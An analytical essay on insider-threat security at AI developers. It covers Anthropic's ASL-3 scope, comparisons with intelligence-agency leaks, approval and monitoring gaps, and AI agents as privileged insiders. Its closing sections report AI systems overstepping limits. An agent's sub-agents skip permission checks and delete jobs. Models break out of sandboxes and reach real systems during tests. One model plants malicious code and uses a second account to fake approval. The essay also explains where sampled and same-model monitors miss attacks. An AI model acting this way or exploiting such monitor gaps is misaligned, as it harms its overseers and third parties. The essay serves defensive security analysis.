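ASL-3 is Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models. It differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Until May 2025, the only insiders ASL-3 explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

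Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The definition depends on access, not on how skilled people are or whom they work for. The earlier standard covered the threat from an engineer with such access and a private grudge, like the one prosecutors attributed to Joshua Schulte. The current standard does not, even if the engineer's permanent access is replaced with temporary access.

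Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a change log in which the company gave its reasons. The standard was partly meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the risk. The standard's other purpose was to address the risk of AI systems sabotaging the company's research from within, which generally does not require stealing weights.

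The argument about theft is weaker than the one about sabotage. The small number of possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it does not reduce the harm, because a single thief can publish a model and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without safeguards. Chelsea Manning, Snowden and Schulte each gave their material to people who published it. A company cannot recall published weights, although it can fix a jailbreak on its own servers.

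Critics also objected that Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect eight days after narrowing it. Others have argued about how many people the definition covers. Staff at the cloud companies that host Claude may be able to reach machines that process its weights. A defender of Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at these partners had authorized access to the weights, but a critic replied that the definition depends on access to the machines. The standard excludes some partner staff if they count as insiders; otherwise, Anthropic has to protect the weights against them.

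Anthropic has since changed its explanation for not protecting against these insiders. In May 2025 it said the threats did not warrant such protection. In February 2026 it said the protection would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Its August report said that no leading AI developer meets that standard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. The later explanation is easier to believe but more worrying, because it means the protection is missing whether or not the company needs it.

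The controls still apply to these insiders, even though the standard excludes them. An infrastructure engineer at Anthropic needs a second person's approval to get access to model weights, but the company does not claim that its controls would stop a determined engineer.

Version 3.4 of the policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by people and AI systems.

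### The intelligence agencies' failures

The NSA reported a cut in its privileged users but could not tell auditors how many it had started with. In its August 31 post, Anthropic likewise reported a reduction without giving numbers. The company may well have them, but outsiders need the figures from before and after the reduction to judge it. RAND's caps have the advantage of requiring a count, because a company cannot limit copying to 20 people without a list of who they are.

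Automated accounts belong on that list too. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered a question about which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

At the CIA, Schulte kept a session and a login key after managers removed his other rights. An hourly identity check would have ended the session that same day, but he could have signed in again with the key because the check doesn't test whether someone still needs access. RAND's rule that permissions lapse unless somebody renews them would have worked better, but only if the host machine enforced it.

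Anthropic has had a gap in internal monitoring similar to the CIA's on DevLAN. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the additional agents that the first agent started. Because of outdated instructions, those additional agents ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company learned of the incident from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

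As at the CIA, research staff at Anthropic had found a quick way to work that the standard safeguards did not cover. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents and has expanded its monitoring to most internal agent use. At the time of the August report, monitoring still did not cover everyone or everything on sensitive clusters.

Monitoring only a sample of activity leaves another gap. Software that checks a random tenth of all actions, and recognizes nine out of ten of the bad ones it checks, has a 9% chance of catching a single bad action but a 99% chance of catching at least one of 50. Such monitoring works well against a slow theft of weights, which takes many steps, but much less well against a deletion, which may take only one.

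An alarm can also fail together with the safeguard it is meant to check. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had no filters for dangerous biology on traffic from the companies it pays to rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in a separate case, a few contractors at such companies obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it but needed an outside tip to find it, as the FBI did with Nathan Laatsch.

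Approving requests out of habit is already a problem. Anthropic asks employees to review many of the commands its coding agents want to run, but says these reviews are weak because they rarely turn up anything malicious. Most users automatically approve simple commands. The February report describes an AI supervisor that raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other software filtered and summarized the alerts, and a researcher read about 20 of the full records each week.

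Fewer alerts would not entirely solve this. Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed monitors' valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. It could also test reviewers with planted requests.

### What companies can and cannot copy

AI developers can most easily borrow the lesson that people can maintain a system without reading its contents. Intelligence reports are useless unless analysts read them, but hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights. A company can therefore deny nearly all its staff access to the weights while still letting them see the model's answers. Limits on outgoing data also work better for weights than for reports, because weights are much larger files.

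AI companies cannot grant security clearances or consult the government's clearance records. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to model weights. These checks are weaker than a government investigation, but companies probably lose less by relying on them than it seems, because Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Laatsch all passed government investigations.

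The weaker legal deterrent may matter more. The Espionage Act protects national defense information, while companies usually have to rely on trade secret law, under which Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison. RAND suggests telling employees that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering, but how much this deters them depends on the sentence a court is likely to impose.

Coworkers can warn of insider threats in both intelligence networks and AI companies. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Teixeira's colleagues also noticed such behavior, but their supervisors did not pass on what they knew. A company with no experience of espionage cases may find it even harder to get employees to report a friend.

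A company's main advantage over an agency like the NSA is speed. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the company's conditions for returning to their usual work. The NSA was still struggling with parts of its program three years after the Snowden leaks. However, auditors found that some projects the NSA had declared finished were incomplete, so Anthropic's timetable is better evidence of effort than of results.

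Adding infrastructure quickly also creates new security gaps. The company said in August that this was partly why its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. An accurate list of privileged accounts may be badly out of date within five months.

### Slower research

Approval rules slow engineers down. If 200 engineers each make five requests a day and wait 15 minutes for each, they spend 250 hours a day waiting, or about the working day of 31 people. They can do other work while they wait, but the interruptions also slow them down. If only one request in 20 needs approval, the total wait falls to 12.5 hours. This is a good argument for reserving approvals for weights, training data and changes to security.

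Stricter security levels disrupt work more. RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of keeping a service running, so engineers might not be able to connect a diagnostic device to an isolated network even during a serious failure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting research methods to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because restrictions on ideas affect conversations and documents throughout the company. A company that adopts such restrictions while its rivals do not may fall behind them, which is a reason to want common rules but does not make the weights any safer in the meantime.

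### Obstacles to whistleblowers

Controls on weights hardly affect whistleblowers, who need documents rather than a working model, but compartments and monitoring affect them much more. An engineer collecting evidence that the company has ignored a danger may look exactly like one preparing to sell secrets, particularly to software that searches for "concerning behavior by insiders".

In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising its full risk reports to all staff with regular internal clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company said that, as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The decision is defensible, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important.

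The policy lets staff report violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. It prohibits retaliation and does not let non-disparagement agreements stop people from raising safety concerns. Outside reviewers must see the full report if it covers highly capable models and the public version is significantly redacted. These measures are stronger than an internal hotline alone, but they still depend on employees trusting that the company will not use its monitoring to find out who complained. Snowden's case also shows that a dispute over official channels can quickly turn into one over whether anyone used them.

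### Who controls the approvals

A two-person rule also gives power to whoever chooses the approvers. An executive who can dismiss both approvers, or change the software that requires them, can in effect act alone. Another danger besides theft is what Banerjee and Aarne call "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to advance their own interests without telling its users. An executive might need only a few trusted engineers to do this, and compartments could keep the rest of the staff from noticing.

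Anthropic recommends that controls bind even the chief executive, but its current governance only partly does this. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether each risk report is adequate, then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. A report needs approval from the board and trust only if it relies heavily on comparisons with the risks from other companies' models. A stronger arrangement for copying or altering model weights would divide the power to approve among custodians in different parts of the company, including some whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

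### AI agents as privileged users

An AI agent that repairs a training cluster needs much of the access a human engineer has. It may have to restart jobs, read logs and change settings, often at night and unsupervised. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system meets the usual definition of an insider risk, because it has authorized access and can use it to cause harm. The definition does not require bad intentions. But most government rules on insiders refer to a "person" or "personnel", so agencies may not apply them to AI.

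The paper cites Snowden and Manning as human precedents and calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or tried to gain extra access. The paper concedes that such behavior in an artificial test does not prove that a model will do the same in ordinary use.

More evidence, again from tests, came in the summer of 2026. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

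The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported another case, in which it had deliberately given several models internet access and run the same security challenge 122 times. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to make the change look approved. Two-person control therefore has to confirm that the two accounts belong to different people.

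Anthropic's preliminary explanation for the incidents is that the models were reckless in pursuing a narrow task and reasoned their way past signs that the systems they had reached were real. It also blames the tests, because it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was. Anthropic does not attribute the incidents to anything like Schulte's grudge, and screening for disloyalty would not have caught them. A hurried administrator who will do almost anything to finish a job is a more useful comparison, and the remedy is to limit what the account can do.

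In some ways an AI agent is easier to control than a person. A company can run it through the same situation thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and withdraw its rights without a disciplinary hearing. Anthropic now has software that can block an escape attempt from a test environment before it happens, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic also asks its models to look for weaknesses in their own sandboxes so that engineers can fix them.

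Copies of a model are less independent than two employees usually are. If two human reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those changes get past both. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, so the second could add almost nothing to the review. Administrators who share a motive for leaking pose a similar problem, but copies of a model have nearly everything in common.

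Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. In a pilot test, its AI supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that exploit a blind spot the supervisor shares with the agent it monitors. A model from another developer would be less likely to have the same blind spot, but using one would mean exposing the company's internal work to a competitor's software. A human reviewer avoids that problem but, unlike software, is likely to stop reading closely after the first few hundred harmless commands.
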